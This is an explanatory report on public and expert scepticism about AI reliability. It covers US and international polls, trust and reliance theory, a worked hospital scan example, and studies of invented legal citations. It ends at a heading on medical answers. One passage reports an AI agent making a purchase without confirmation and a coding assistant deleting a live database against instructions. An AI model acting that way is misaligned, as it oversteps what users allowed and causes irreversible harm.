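# Public and expert scepticism about AI reliability, and what it means for trust in high-stakes uses

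## What reliability and trust mean when errors are costly

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer medical questions, draft contracts, write software and read scans, and all of them make mistakes. People disagree about how far those mistakes should limit the use of AI in fields such as medicine, law, finance and defence. In late 2026, public scepticism persisted despite AI's wide use and its reported part in a major mathematical proof. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, quotes Alpöge as saying that he discovered it "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly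 users at 1.2 billion. Yet Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 76% of US adults think they can trust AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever. AP-NORC (2026), a US polling centre, found that scepticism persisted even as daily use of chatbots nearly doubled in two years.

This is partly explained by the fact that nobody had to trust Claude to believe the proof. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Within a day dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. The volunteers ran these checks on an inert copy in case the original contained malicious code. On that basis, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification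 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. A doctor looking at an AI's verdict on a scan has no comparable check. The patient's condition will eventually show whether the verdict was right, but that may take months. Where checking is slow, costly or impossible, people have to judge how reliable the system is to decide how much to depend on it.

### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the share of cases in which a system's output is correct. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to read 10,000 scans a year, and the system is 90% accurate, so it gets 1,000 scans wrong. If the hospital wants accuracy of at least 99%, it can accept no more than 100 errors, so it must prevent or catch at least 900 of the 1,000.

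Reliability is how dependably a system does its job. A reliable system works the same way each time and under changed conditions, gives warning when it may fail, and does limited harm when it does fail. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long thought in these terms. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies them to AI agents, which take actions through software tools as well as answering questions. It scores consistency, robustness, predictability and safety separately from accuracy. On this account, a highly capable system can be unreliable, and a weaker one can be very reliable within its limits.

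The distinction affects how much work an AI system can save the hospital. Suppose two systems each misread 1,000 of its 10,000 scans a year, so both are 90% accurate. The first misreads every scan from one ageing machine and no others. The hospital can send that machine's scans to its radiologists and let the AI read the other 9,000. The second makes its errors at random, so staff who want to find them must check all 10,000 scans, and the system saves little work.

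Rabanser and colleagues go further and adopt a principle from safety engineering, that a system which fails in expected ways is preferable to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. That seems too strong as a general rule, because predictability matters most when failures are common. A system that erred at random on ten scans a year would meet the hospital's target without a radiologist, and most hospitals would choose it over the one with the ageing machine.

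### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

A system is trustworthy for a task to the extent that it does the task well. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system whose output they cannot fully check. It draws on perceived accuracy, which is how often the person believes the system is right. This may differ from how often it actually is right. Reliance is acting on the system's output, whatever the person says about it.

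Researchers have not always distinguished trust from reliance. In *Trust in automation*, a broad review of research on people and machines, Lee and See (2004) compared definitions and chose to treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they stand to lose something. The definition they describe as the most widely used, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), is closer to action and treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. Under both definitions, trust comes before behaviour but does not determine it. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions shape behaviour, but other factors also influence the process. An operator who trusts a machine may still not use it because there is no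 time to switch it on, or because doing so takes more effort than it saves.

People can also use AI heavily while trusting it little. A student who thinks a chatbot is often wrong may still use it every day, because a wrong answer does little harm and the alternative is an hour in the library. Low trust in a poll also does not show that the public is mistaken. Someone who tells Quinnipiac University that they can trust AI "only some of the time" may be underrating it or describing it accurately, since the question covers all information that AI generates, from arithmetic to legal advice.

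People also base their trust on more than error rates. Lee and See group the grounds for trust into performance (what the system does and has done), process (how it works, and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether the present use fits their intent). A patient might accept that an AI reads scans better than a radiologist and still object to it because nobody can explain its readings or because the hospital bought it to cut staff, and better accuracy would not resolve either objection.

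### Over-trust and under-trust

Trust is appropriate when it matches how reliable the system is for the task at hand, and people err by trusting too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called the resulting behaviours misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting a machine that could have helped. Lee and See traced misuse to over-trust, where trust exceeds what the system can do, and disuse to distrust or under-trust, where it falls short. Their example of over-trust is a crew who left the autopilot in control while it crashed their Airbus A320. They illustrate under-trust with a case that is probably more common, in which paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and the mills lost much of the benefit.

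False alarms are a common cause of disuse. As Parasuraman and Riley explain, designers often set the balance between false alarms and missed cases without considering how rare the condition is. Suppose that 100 of the hospital's 10,000 patients have the disease, and that the AI errs on 10% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. It then catches 90 sick patients, misses 10, and raises 990 false alarms. It makes 1,000 errors, as before, but now eleven of every twelve alarms are false. Radiologists who learn to ignore the alarms because most are false will also ignore the correct ones.

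A machine that marked every scan as clear would raise no false alarms and would be wrong on 100 scans, just within the hospital's 1% error limit, but it would miss every sick patient. Any real hospital would need separate limits for missed disease and false alarms.

Users are not solely to blame for misuse and disuse, because both can also result from what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse of automation. Designers and managers commit this abuse when they automate whatever they can without due regard for how people will perform afterwards. The human role becomes whatever is left over, as when a radiologist's job shrinks to watching a screen of mostly correct verdicts.

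The right amount of trust overall is not enough either. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and a system's capability, and they add two further properties. Resolution is how precisely trust changes with capability. A doctor who feels about equally comfortable with a system that is 90% accurate and one that is 99% accurate has poor resolution, since the first makes ten times as many errors. Specificity is whether a person trusts particular functions at particular times or the machine as a whole. A doctor with specific trust might rely on the AI for broken bones but not for early tumours, and stop using it altogether on a day when the scanner is malfunctioning.

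A trusting temperament is a poor guide to whether someone will miss a machine's failures. In one condition of a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while less complacent people caught 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do.

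### Uneven ability

Specific trust requires knowing what a system is good at, which is hard to find out with present-day AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) describe what many researchers call the jagged frontier, in which AI fails at tasks that people find easy and succeeds at ones they find hard. Systems that summarise vast amounts of text and converse in dozens of languages have miscounted the letters in common words, or failed a familiar riddle once someone rephrased it. Similar unevenness appears in advanced mathematics. In August 2026 Alpöge announced an answer to an old question about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere, in a paper of nearly 100 pages written using Claude. Quanta Magazine reports that Mohammed Abouzaid, a topologist at Stanford, called the paper "so poorly written".

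People can judge a person's ability from a few examples because human skills tend to come in a familiar order. An examiner who watches a trainee radiologist read several difficult scans correctly can assume that the trainee will manage the simple ones. The same inference fails with AI, and seeing how a system does on one task often doesn't help people predict how it will do on another.

Even if an AI is equally reliable on every kind of scan, a small test reveals little about rare errors. An AI that is wrong on 10% of scans will get ten in a row right about 35% of the time, so a flawless demonstration of that size is weak evidence of reliability. To be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%, the hospital would need about 300 correct readings in a row. This assumes that the test scans resemble the scans to come. If the AI's ability varies unpredictably between, say, twenty kinds of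 scan, the hospital would need about 300 correct readings in a row for each kind, or about 6,000 in all.

Uneven abilities need not remain a problem for users, though. Anthis and colleagues point out that a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and incapable of conversation, yet people rely on it without hesitation because they know where its abilities stop. In their account, it matters how well a tool's pattern of successes and failures matches what people already expect, and how clearly people can see that pattern. When the pattern doesn't match their expectations, people can still learn it through experience. This is harder with AI models because the pattern is much more complicated than a calculator's and may change with a new version of the model.

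### What makes a use high-stakes

A high-stakes use is one in which an error can cause someone to lose their life, health, liberty, livelihood or a large sum of money. Such uses are therefore defined mainly by the severity of errors, which alone can change the acceptable error rate by many orders of magnitude. Rabanser and colleagues cite a target from US aviation regulators of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By contrast, an AI that recommends films could be wrong a third of the time and keep its users.

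Of two equally severe errors, the one that cannot be undone is worse. In one incident that Rabanser and colleagues list, an OpenAI agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. In another, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database against its instructions. A shop can refund a purchase, but a deleted database is lost unless someone kept a copy, and no one can undo surgery on a healthy organ.

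It also matters whether the person who bears the risk chose it. Someone who asks a chatbot which shares to buy can weigh its record against their own savings and stop whenever they like. A defendant whose judge consults a risk score did not choose the software and may not know it exists. Likewise, the hospital's patients live with the errors, but its managers set the target. Choosing the risk does not make an error smaller, but it changes who is entitled to say that a 10% error rate is good enough.

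The harm from an error also depends on whether anyone notices it in time. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. In the first hour, a small correction would have been enough. The harm a system does is roughly the number of its errors, multiplied by the share that nobody catches in time and by the harm each of those causes. That share was close to zero for the Riemann proof, which is why mathematicians could accept millions of lines of code that none of them had read, but it can be close to one for missed tumours.

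### Four views of the same hospital

People draw four different conclusions from the hospital and its 1,000 errors. Some would keep AI out of high-stakes decisions until tests show it is reliable enough, which here means at most 100 wrong readings a year. Others would use it now if it makes fewer errors than the radiologists who would otherwise read the scans, since patients face errors either way. A third group would let the AI read the scans if a person reviews its readings before anyone acts on them. A fourth considers accuracy less important than settling who answers for a wrong reading and whether the patient can challenge it.

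## What the public and users say about AI's reliability

Since late 2025, pollsters have asked Americans in at least four ways whether they trust AI's answers, and the share expressing trust has ranged from about a fifth to a half. Quinnipiac University asked adults by telephone how much of the time they think they can trust information generated by AI. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked more simply how much people trust the information AI provides. YouGov asked online about trust in AI when it makes recommendations or provides information. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) came closest to asking about accuracy, with a question on how confident people are that information from AI chatbots or search results is "reliable and factual".

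| Poll of US adults | Date and sample | Strongest trust | In between | Little or no trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORC | November 2025, 1,090 | 5% a lot | 45% some | 50% not much or none |
| YouGov | December 2025, 1,287 | 5% a lot | 26% somewhat, 23% neutral | 41% not much or not at all |
| Quinnipiac University | March 2026, 1,397 | 21% most or almost all of the time | 49% only some of the time | 27% hardly ever |
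| AP-NORC | July–August 2026, 1,036 | 9% extremely or very confident | 41% somewhat confident | 49% not very or not at all confident |

Wording probably accounts for much of the spread. Someone who finds AI right on most questions and wrong on a few could tell NORC that they have "some" trust and tell Quinnipiac University that they can trust it "only some of the time". NORC would count that person in the trusting half of the country, and Quinnipiac would count them in the sceptical three-quarters. The polls agree more about strong trust, which is rare whatever the wording. The 21% in the Quinnipiac poll includes only 3% who think they can trust AI almost all of the time.

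People also have low confidence in other sources of information. When AP-NORC asked how often various sources are based on facts, 41% of adults said rarely or never for AI chat programs. That is close to the 40% who said so of policymakers' decisions and lower than the share for either party's campaign messages. Chat programs were rated always or often factual by 16%, compared with 18% for the news media. AI does worse when people have to accept it as an authority. If an AI had verified something, 9% would be very or extremely likely to consider it factual, compared with 49% if scientists had. AI chatbots also ranked last among the 15 sources of information about the government that AP-NORC listed, with 7% of adults trusting them a great deal or quite a bit.

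People who say they know more about AI are less likely to distrust it outright, but not much more likely to trust it strongly. In the Quinnipiac poll, 44% of people who said they knew hardly anything about AI said they could hardly ever trust it, compared with 25% of those who said they knew a great deal. Yet even in the second group, only a quarter trusted it most or almost all of the time. The pattern was similar for education. Graduates were less likely than other adults to answer "hardly ever" (19% against 32%), but mostly because more of them answered "only some of the time".

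### Confidence in the answers and fear of the effects

Polls differ on whether trust in AI is rising. In the trend tables from Quinnipiac University (2026), the share who trusted AI was 22% in April 2025 and 21% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share who had used AI to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who had used it to analyse data rose from 17% to 27%. The usage figures are not fully comparable, because the pollster changed the list of uses it read out and the share who gave no answer fell from 11% to 4%. But those changes can't easily explain a 14-point rise in research use, and the share who volunteered that they had never used AI also fell, from 33% to 27%.

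AP-NORC, by contrast, found that confidence rose over a longer period. The share of adults with little or no confidence that AI's information was reliable and factual fell from 64% in 2024 to 49% in August 2026, a change well outside the margin of error. The two results are compatible if most of the rise in confidence came before April 2025 or after March 2026. The wording may matter too, since a person can move from "not very" to "somewhat" confident without choosing "most of the time" in the other survey.

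Public opinion of AI's effects has become more negative. In the same AP-NORC poll, 52% expected AI to hurt society more than help it over the next ten years, up from 44% in a 2025 survey. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which draws on its research with Bentley University, found that 39% of Americans think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Another 52% think it does equal amounts of harm and good, and 9% think it does more good.

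Gallup also asked how well AI does particular jobs. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who think AI performs worse than people fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of the shift was towards thinking AI does about as well as a person, with few people saying it does better. More people still rate AI below humans than above them on all of these tasks. The share who see more harm than good ended the period almost exactly where it began (40% in 2023) even though perceived performance improved, which suggests that views on harm reflect more than judgements of accuracy.

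Young adults show the split most clearly. In the Quinnipiac poll, those born between 1997 and 2008 were about the most trusting generation, and 26% said they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time. But Gallup found that respondents under 30 had turned against AI faster than any other age group, and 47% of them now see more harm than good. Their main complaint is probably about jobs rather than wrong answers, since 81% of the same generation told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities, the highest share of any age group.

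The same caution applies to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), which polled 2,140 adults in late September. 64% held that view, but the question was about pace rather than reliability. A person could think AI is developing too fast because it makes too many mistakes or because they worry that it works too well.

### Sectors, actions and other countries

Americans trust AI less in fields where errors do more harm. In a YouGov survey, 19% of adults trusted AI in financial services and 48% distrusted it. In health and personal care, the figures were 23% and 46%. Trust did not exceed distrust in any industry, though the two were equal, at 31%, in leisure and entertainment. These answers mix beliefs about accuracy with worries about privacy and the companies involved, so they do not show that people think AI is worse at finance than at medicine.

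More people trust AI to give advice than to act. While 31% trusted it at least somewhat to inform or recommend, only 18% would trust it to make a decision or take an action, and 53% would not. And 68% said they would not, even in principle, trust AI to act on their behalf without their reviewing each action. Most AI agents are designed to need less review than that, since an agent that needs approval for every step saves its user little time.

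All of these findings come from the United States, which is a poor guide to opinion in the rest of the world. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) collects surveys from dozens of countries, which show more favourable views of AI. The pollster Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025. Across those countries, 59% agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year before, although 52% said that such products make them nervous.

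A survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG is the nearest thing to a global measure of both trust in AI and use of it. According to Stanford HAI, 58% of employees said they regularly or semi-regularly used AI at work, and 53% trusted it for work. In India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, more than 80% used it regularly, and trust was similarly high. In most of Europe and North America, about half used it, and trust was several points lower than use, at 40% to 48%. The online samples in poorer countries lean towards young, urban and educated people, so the survey probably exaggerates the contrast somewhat. But people in countries with higher AI use do seem to trust it more, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people everywhere rely on tools they don't trust.

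### What 80,508 users said

Polls of the general public include many people who have never used AI. The largest source on users' views by far is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. In December 2025 the company invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview about their hopes and fears for AI, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. A version of Claude interviewed them and asked follow-up questions. Claude then sorted their answers into categories.

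Unreliability was the most common worry. When the interviewer asked whether AI could develop in ways contrary to what people wanted or valued, 26.7% raised problems such as hallucinations, fake citations or the burden of checking. Jobs and the economy came next at 22.3%, then loss of human autonomy at 21.9%. People raised 2.3 concerns on average, and for many people unreliability was not the main one. Concern about jobs was the best predictor of a person's overall attitude to AI, so unreliability doesn't seem to be what turns people against the technology.

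Anthropic also counted how many people discussed certain benefits and harms anywhere in the interview. On this broader count, 37% complained that AI's unreliability gets in the way of good decisions, while 22% named better decisions as a benefit. The company compared five such pairs, including learning against loss of thinking skills and time saved against time wasted. Decision-making was the only pair in which people brought up the harm more often than the benefit.

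Most of the complaints came from experience. Of all interviewees, 29% had run into the problem themselves and another 8% only expected it. By comparison, fewer than half of the people who worried that AI erodes thinking skills had seen it happen. One American researcher described "a large, slow hallucination", a run of answers that were consistent, confident and wrong in ways that compounded. Public doubts about reliability therefore do not come only from news reports or from people who have never tried AI.

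Nearly half of lawyers had experienced AI's unreliability first-hand, yet lawyers also reported the highest rates of making better decisions because of AI. Both findings may arise because lawyers are well placed to catch errors, for example by looking up whether a cited case exists, and can then safely use the rest of the output. People in law, finance, government and healthcare raised unreliability at nearly twice the average rate.

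These numbers call for caution. Anthropic was studying its own customers, and its model, Claude, both interviewed them and sorted their answers, so any bias in how Claude understands complaints about AI affects all the results. The participants had found Claude useful enough to keep using it, so the study missed people who gave up on chatbots after a bad mistake. The interviewer also asked about hopes before fears, which may have made people's answers more favourable. This suggests that dissatisfaction with reliability could be higher among everyone who has tried AI. The sample of 80,000 doesn't correct for this, because the participants were volunteers.

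The 29% is a share of people, not an error rate, so someone who has seen one invented citation in three years counts the same as someone who sees one every morning. Heavy users have more chances to encounter an error, so first-hand experience of unreliability would spread with use even if the models were improving. Two-thirds of those interviewed were positive about AI overall, despite their complaints.

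### Two figures that shrink on inspection

Two results from 2026 suggest that many users rely on AI without checking its advice, even if they know it makes mistakes. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) commissioned a January poll of 1,007 adults, in which 51% had relied on AI for important health decisions without consulting a medical professional. In the same poll, the share open to AI in their own care had fallen from 52% in 2024 to 42%. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) presented a Morning Consult poll in which 58% of heavy users had acted on AI's advice in the past week without checking it elsewhere.

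The medical centre's 51% is very unlikely to be a share of all adults surveyed, although the centre described it that way and CIDRAP's *Polls show most Americans still prefer providers to AI for health advice* repeated the description. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) found in June that 51% of US adults use AI chatbots for any purpose, and the figure in February was 49%. If the medical centre's description were right, every chatbot user in the country would have had to make an important medical decision with only a chatbot's help. KFF (2026), a health research organisation that polled 1,343 adults about a month after the Ohio State survey, found that 32% had turned to AI for any health information or advice in the past year.

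The most likely explanation is that the 51% covers only people who had used AI for health. *Public comfort with AI in health care falls, Ohio State survey finds*, an article in the radiology news outlet AuntMinnie, gives that group as the base for other figures from the same poll, such as the 62% who used AI to understand symptoms. If so, and if 32% of adults have used AI for health, as KFF found, the 51% would amount to about 16% of adults. Alternatively, respondents may have counted the AI-written summaries at the top of search results, which would include many people who never open a chatbot.

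A separate calculation gives a similar figure. According to KFF, 29% of adults had used AI for advice on their physical health, and 58% of those later followed up with a doctor. That leaves about 12% of adults who used it and did not follow up, some of whom surely didn't need to see a doctor. So the share of Americans who make important health decisions with AI alone is probably closer to one in seven than to one in two, though that is still tens of millions of people.

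The Morning Consult figure has a clearer base, but a small one. The 58% is a share of the 18% of the 1,501 adults polled who use AI several times a day, so it represents about a tenth of the population. Among all adults, roughly one in four had acted on an AI answer without checking it during the week. The Washington AI Network presented that finding alongside another, that 28% of adults had asked a chatbot about a symptom or medication in the same week. These were separate results, and the unchecked answers could have been about any subject, so they don't show that a quarter of the country had taken unchecked medical advice. The network released the poll for a gala sponsored by AI companies, including Anthropic and Microsoft, and offers the full tables only to journalists.

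Heavy users also tend to be more careful. In the same poll, 34% of them always checked AI's answers against another source, compared with 15% of Americans overall. The 15% appears to include the third of adults who have never used a chatbot. If so, about 22% of users always check. A person who asks twenty questions a day can be more careful than average and still accept one answer a week without checking it.

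### Why people use what they say they distrust

These corrections narrow the gap between what people say and what they do, but don't close it. Even if all of the 21% of adults who told Quinnipiac they trust AI most of the time had used it for research, another 30% of adults used it for research without trusting it that often.

One explanation, supported by a fair amount of evidence, is that people keep AI for easy or harmless tasks. In three polls, people seem happier to let AI inform a decision than make one. Quinnipiac University found that 51% had used AI to research something they were curious about, but only 20% had used it for medical advice. KFF found that 27% of adults had used AI to look up symptoms or general information about a condition, while 16% had asked it for help deciding whether to seek care. Before the 2026 midterm elections, 21% told AP-NORC that they had used or would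 use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue, and 10% to decide whom to vote for.

But people also often ask AI questions that are neither easy nor harmless. Besides the 28% who asked about a symptom or medication in a single week, 21% in the Morning Consult poll asked a legal question and 21% asked about money or taxes. Users have to judge for themselves which questions are safe to ask. PBS's *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (2026) describes Tiffany Davis, a Texan who takes weight-loss injections and consults ChatGPT about her symptoms instead of calling her doctor. "I use it for anything that I'm experiencing," she said. She can't choose between ChatGPT and her doctor based on whether a symptom is minor, because that is part of what she needs to find out.

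A better explanation for most of the gap between the public's distrust of AI and its use of AI is that surveys ask questions that are too general and combine one group's distrust with another group's use. When pollsters separate users from non-users, trust rises with use. NORC found that 80% of daily users had some or a lot of trust in AI's information, compared with 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never use it. On those figures, people who never use AI make up about 60% of everyone with little or no trust, and people who use it at least weekly make up about a sixth.

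Trust and use are even more closely linked when surveys ask about a specific use. In a KFF poll, 69% of people who had used AI for advice about their physical health said they trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't. These findings don't establish which comes first. Using AI may build trust, as NORC's researchers suggest, or people who already trust AI may be the ones who try it, and those who have bad experiences may stop using it. Only surveys that follow the same people over time could distinguish between these explanations.

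Two polls still suggest that about a third of the people who ask AI about their health distrust the answers. In late 2025 Gallup surveyed 5,660 adults for West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026), and asked those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days whether they trusted what it told them. A third did, a third neither trusted nor distrusted it, and 34% distrusted it. KFF found a much higher level of trust, 69%, but counted a "fair amount" of trust as trust. The remaining 31% in its poll is close to West Health's 34%.

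Convenience is the most likely reason people use AI for health information they distrust. In KFF's survey, 65% of those who had used AI for health said a major reason was wanting quick or immediate information or support, while only 18% said a major reason was that the information was as reliable as a health professional's. In the West Health survey, 71% wanted answers quickly and 67% were curious what AI would say. Most people use AI in addition to seeing a doctor, since 84% of recent users still saw a healthcare provider, and 46% of those who had used AI for health information felt more confident asking their provider questions as a result. Using a source you distrust is reasonable if someone better qualified will check its answers before you act on them.

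Among recent users, 14% skipped a visit they would otherwise have made because of what AI told them. West Health projects this to 14 million Americans, but that is impossible on its own figures, since 14% of the 66 million who have ever used AI for health is about 9 million. Cost is part of the reason people use AI for health. Among recent health users earning under $24,000 a year, 32% had used AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. People who cannot pay for a visit may have to choose between an answer they doubt and no answer, so the distrust they report in polls is a poor guide to what they will do.

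Checking AI's answers would resolve users' doubts, but it takes away much of the convenience, since most users were trying to save time. Those who don't check are relying on answers they have said they do not trust. Only 20% of adults told AP-NORC that it is easy to verify whether AI's information is accurate, and 42% said it is difficult. One user Anthropic interviewed called the need to check a permanent "fact-check tax", because an assistant that sounds sure and is often wrong makes everything it says suspect.

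## Where experts and tests find AI unreliable

AI experts expect much more good from AI than the public does, but they are about as worried about inaccurate answers. Stanford HAI compares two surveys that Pew Research Center ran in 2024, one of 5,410 US adults and one of 1,013 AI experts. Pew defined experts as people in the US who had written for or presented at an AI conference in 2023 or 2024 and whose work relates to AI. In these surveys, 84% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 44% of the public. The gap was wider for how people do their jobs (73% against 23%). Few in either group expected a positive effect on elections (11% against 9%), and only 32% of experts and 19% of the public expected one on criminal justice.

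These answers are forecasts, so an expert can give a favourable one while thinking today's chatbots are unreliable, and many seem to. In Pew's report on the surveys, 70% of the experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. The two groups disagree more about how fast AI will improve. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and the public to predict AI's capabilities, the two groups agreed in only 9% of cases. Where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. Pew's experts also make their living from AI, which may make them better informed, more hopeful or both.

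Software developers use AI in their own work and soon see when it fails. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of developers used AI tools or planned to, while 33% trusted the tools' accuracy and 46% distrusted it. YouGov found similar levels of trust (31%) and distrust (41%) among US adults later that year, so working with AI does not seem to have made developers more confident than anyone else. Their most common complaint, made by 66%, was that AI gives answers that are almost right. But developers can run the code to see whether it works, which makes it safer to use a tool they doubt. The survey predates the 2026 models.

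Surveys of doctors provide less evidence about reliability. In the American Medical Association's 2024 survey, 66% of physicians used AI in their work, up from 38% a year earlier, and more were mainly excited about it (35%) than mainly concerned (25%). They were more positive than the public, but the question was about AI in general, and the most common uses were paperwork such as visit notes. Lawyers have had more trouble with accuracy, and nearly half of those Anthropic interviewed had encountered AI errors first-hand.

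### Counting invented citations

Courts keep an unusually full public record of AI's mistakes because judges write about them. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, maintains a database of court decisions in cases where AI invented citations or other material. It held 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to Robert (2026), *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin started it in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem for the courts, and concluded that there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

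The barrister Matthew Lee, who keeps a similar list for the UK, is more pessimistic. In February 2025 he knew of two or three British cases and expected better technology to solve the problem. By October 2026 his list had reached 100 entries, some of them only suspected cases, and he still calls the problem significant (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

Neither list shows how common these incidents are, because both count incidents without counting the filings in which one could have occurred. Clio, which sells AI tools to lawyers, tries to estimate the rate in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026). It compares about 955 American cases from Charlotin's database with roughly 40 million US cases filed since January 2023. That gives about one case in 41,000, which sounds negligible.

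Clio itself gives two reasons not to treat this as an error rate. The 955 includes only the fakes that someone caught, and the 40 million includes cases in which nobody used AI. Both make the true rate higher, possibly by a lot. By October the American count had risen to 1,492, according to the legal technology vendor Vaquill (2026). If people used a chatbot to draft filings in 5% of the 40 million cases, and the database captures one in ten of the cases with fakes, the 1,492 would represent about 15,000 cases out of 2 million, or one in 134. Both assumptions are guesses, but nobody has good figures to use instead, and together they raise the estimated rate 200-fold.

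The same gap makes it hard to say who errs most. People representing themselves account for 64% of Lee's entries and lawyers for 18%, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these figures don't establish comparative error rates, because that would require knowing how many filings each group drafted with AI. Comparisons between countries have the same problem. About two-thirds of Charlotin's cases are American, and he says his coverage of the US is particularly strong because its court records are more accessible.

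The number of new cases has begun to fall. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin largely credits better models. The fourth-quarter figure is low partly because the quarter was little more than half over and cases take time to come to light. The database grew by 150 between 10 October and late November, more than the 117 it shows for the fourth quarter, so some of the additions were probably older cases. The decline of about 19% from the first quarter to the third is harder to dismiss. It could come from better models, but also from filers who check more or from judges who no longer think a fake citation worth mentioning.

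### From a count to a rate

To measure an error rate, researchers need to know how many attempts the system made. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They checked all of the resulting case citations, about 8,000, against legal databases. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the reference belonged to a case with a different name.

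By that definition, the early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The best GPT-4o model of mid-2024 invented 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57%. That is about five times the older model's rate, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance.

These rates are per citation, but a court receives whole documents. The models averaged about 11 citations per document. If errors occurred at random, a model with a 1.23% rate would put at least one fake citation in 13% of its documents, and a model with a 6.57% rate in 53%. Errors probably cluster, which would leave more documents with no fakes and put more fakes in the rest. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so checking can take more work even as the error rate falls.

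The study has biases in both directions. Liu and colleagues modelled their prompts on filings that had already got someone into trouble, which may have made errors more likely than in ordinary legal drafting. But their definition of an error leaves out real cases cited for claims they do not support. They also found that the number of court filings with fake citations was still growing. Charlotin's count later fell, which is compatible with their finding because the newest model they tested was already about a year old by then.

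The errors that their definition leaves out may now be more important than those it covers. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations and false statements of law. These can take longer to catch, because a clerk can discover in a minute that a case does not exist but has to read a real case to see that it does not support an argument. A database built around fake citations could therefore shrink while courts were misled just as often.

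AI can help with the checking, but not yet very efficiently. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked AI agents to find them. An agent using GPT-5, a model from August 2025, caught 84.4% of the errors overall but only 52.8% of wrong page references. It scored 55% on a combined measure of errors caught and false alarms avoided, which implies that about six in ten of its alarms were false. About a quarter of the citations in the test were wrong, and in briefs with fewer errors, an even larger share of the alarms would be false.

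The agent also found several citation errors in briefs that lawyers had written before chatbots existed. A fair account of AI's harm would subtract the errors lawyers would have made anyway. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) does this for scientific papers. It measures the share of references that match no known publication, uses the share from before chatbots as a baseline for ordinary errors, and counts any later excess as hallucination. If 2% of references failed to match before and 2.5% fail now, AI would be responsible for only the extra half a percentage point. Nobody has done the same for court filings on a similar scale.

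Research tools made for lawyers look up real cases before they answer, which should reduce invention. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Dahl and colleagues (2025) tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024 and found that each hallucinated in 17% to 33% of its answers. These figures are not comparable with the 1.23% for GPT-4o, because they are shares of answers rather than of citations and also count real cases that did not support the point.

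In October 2025 the evaluation company Vals AI published scores for three legal research products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on the same research questions. The four AI systems scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. Both groups lost at least a fifth of the marks, so the results don't show that AI is accurate enough for legal research, but they do make it harder to object to the AI systems on grounds of accuracy alone.

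### Medical answers and the people who use them

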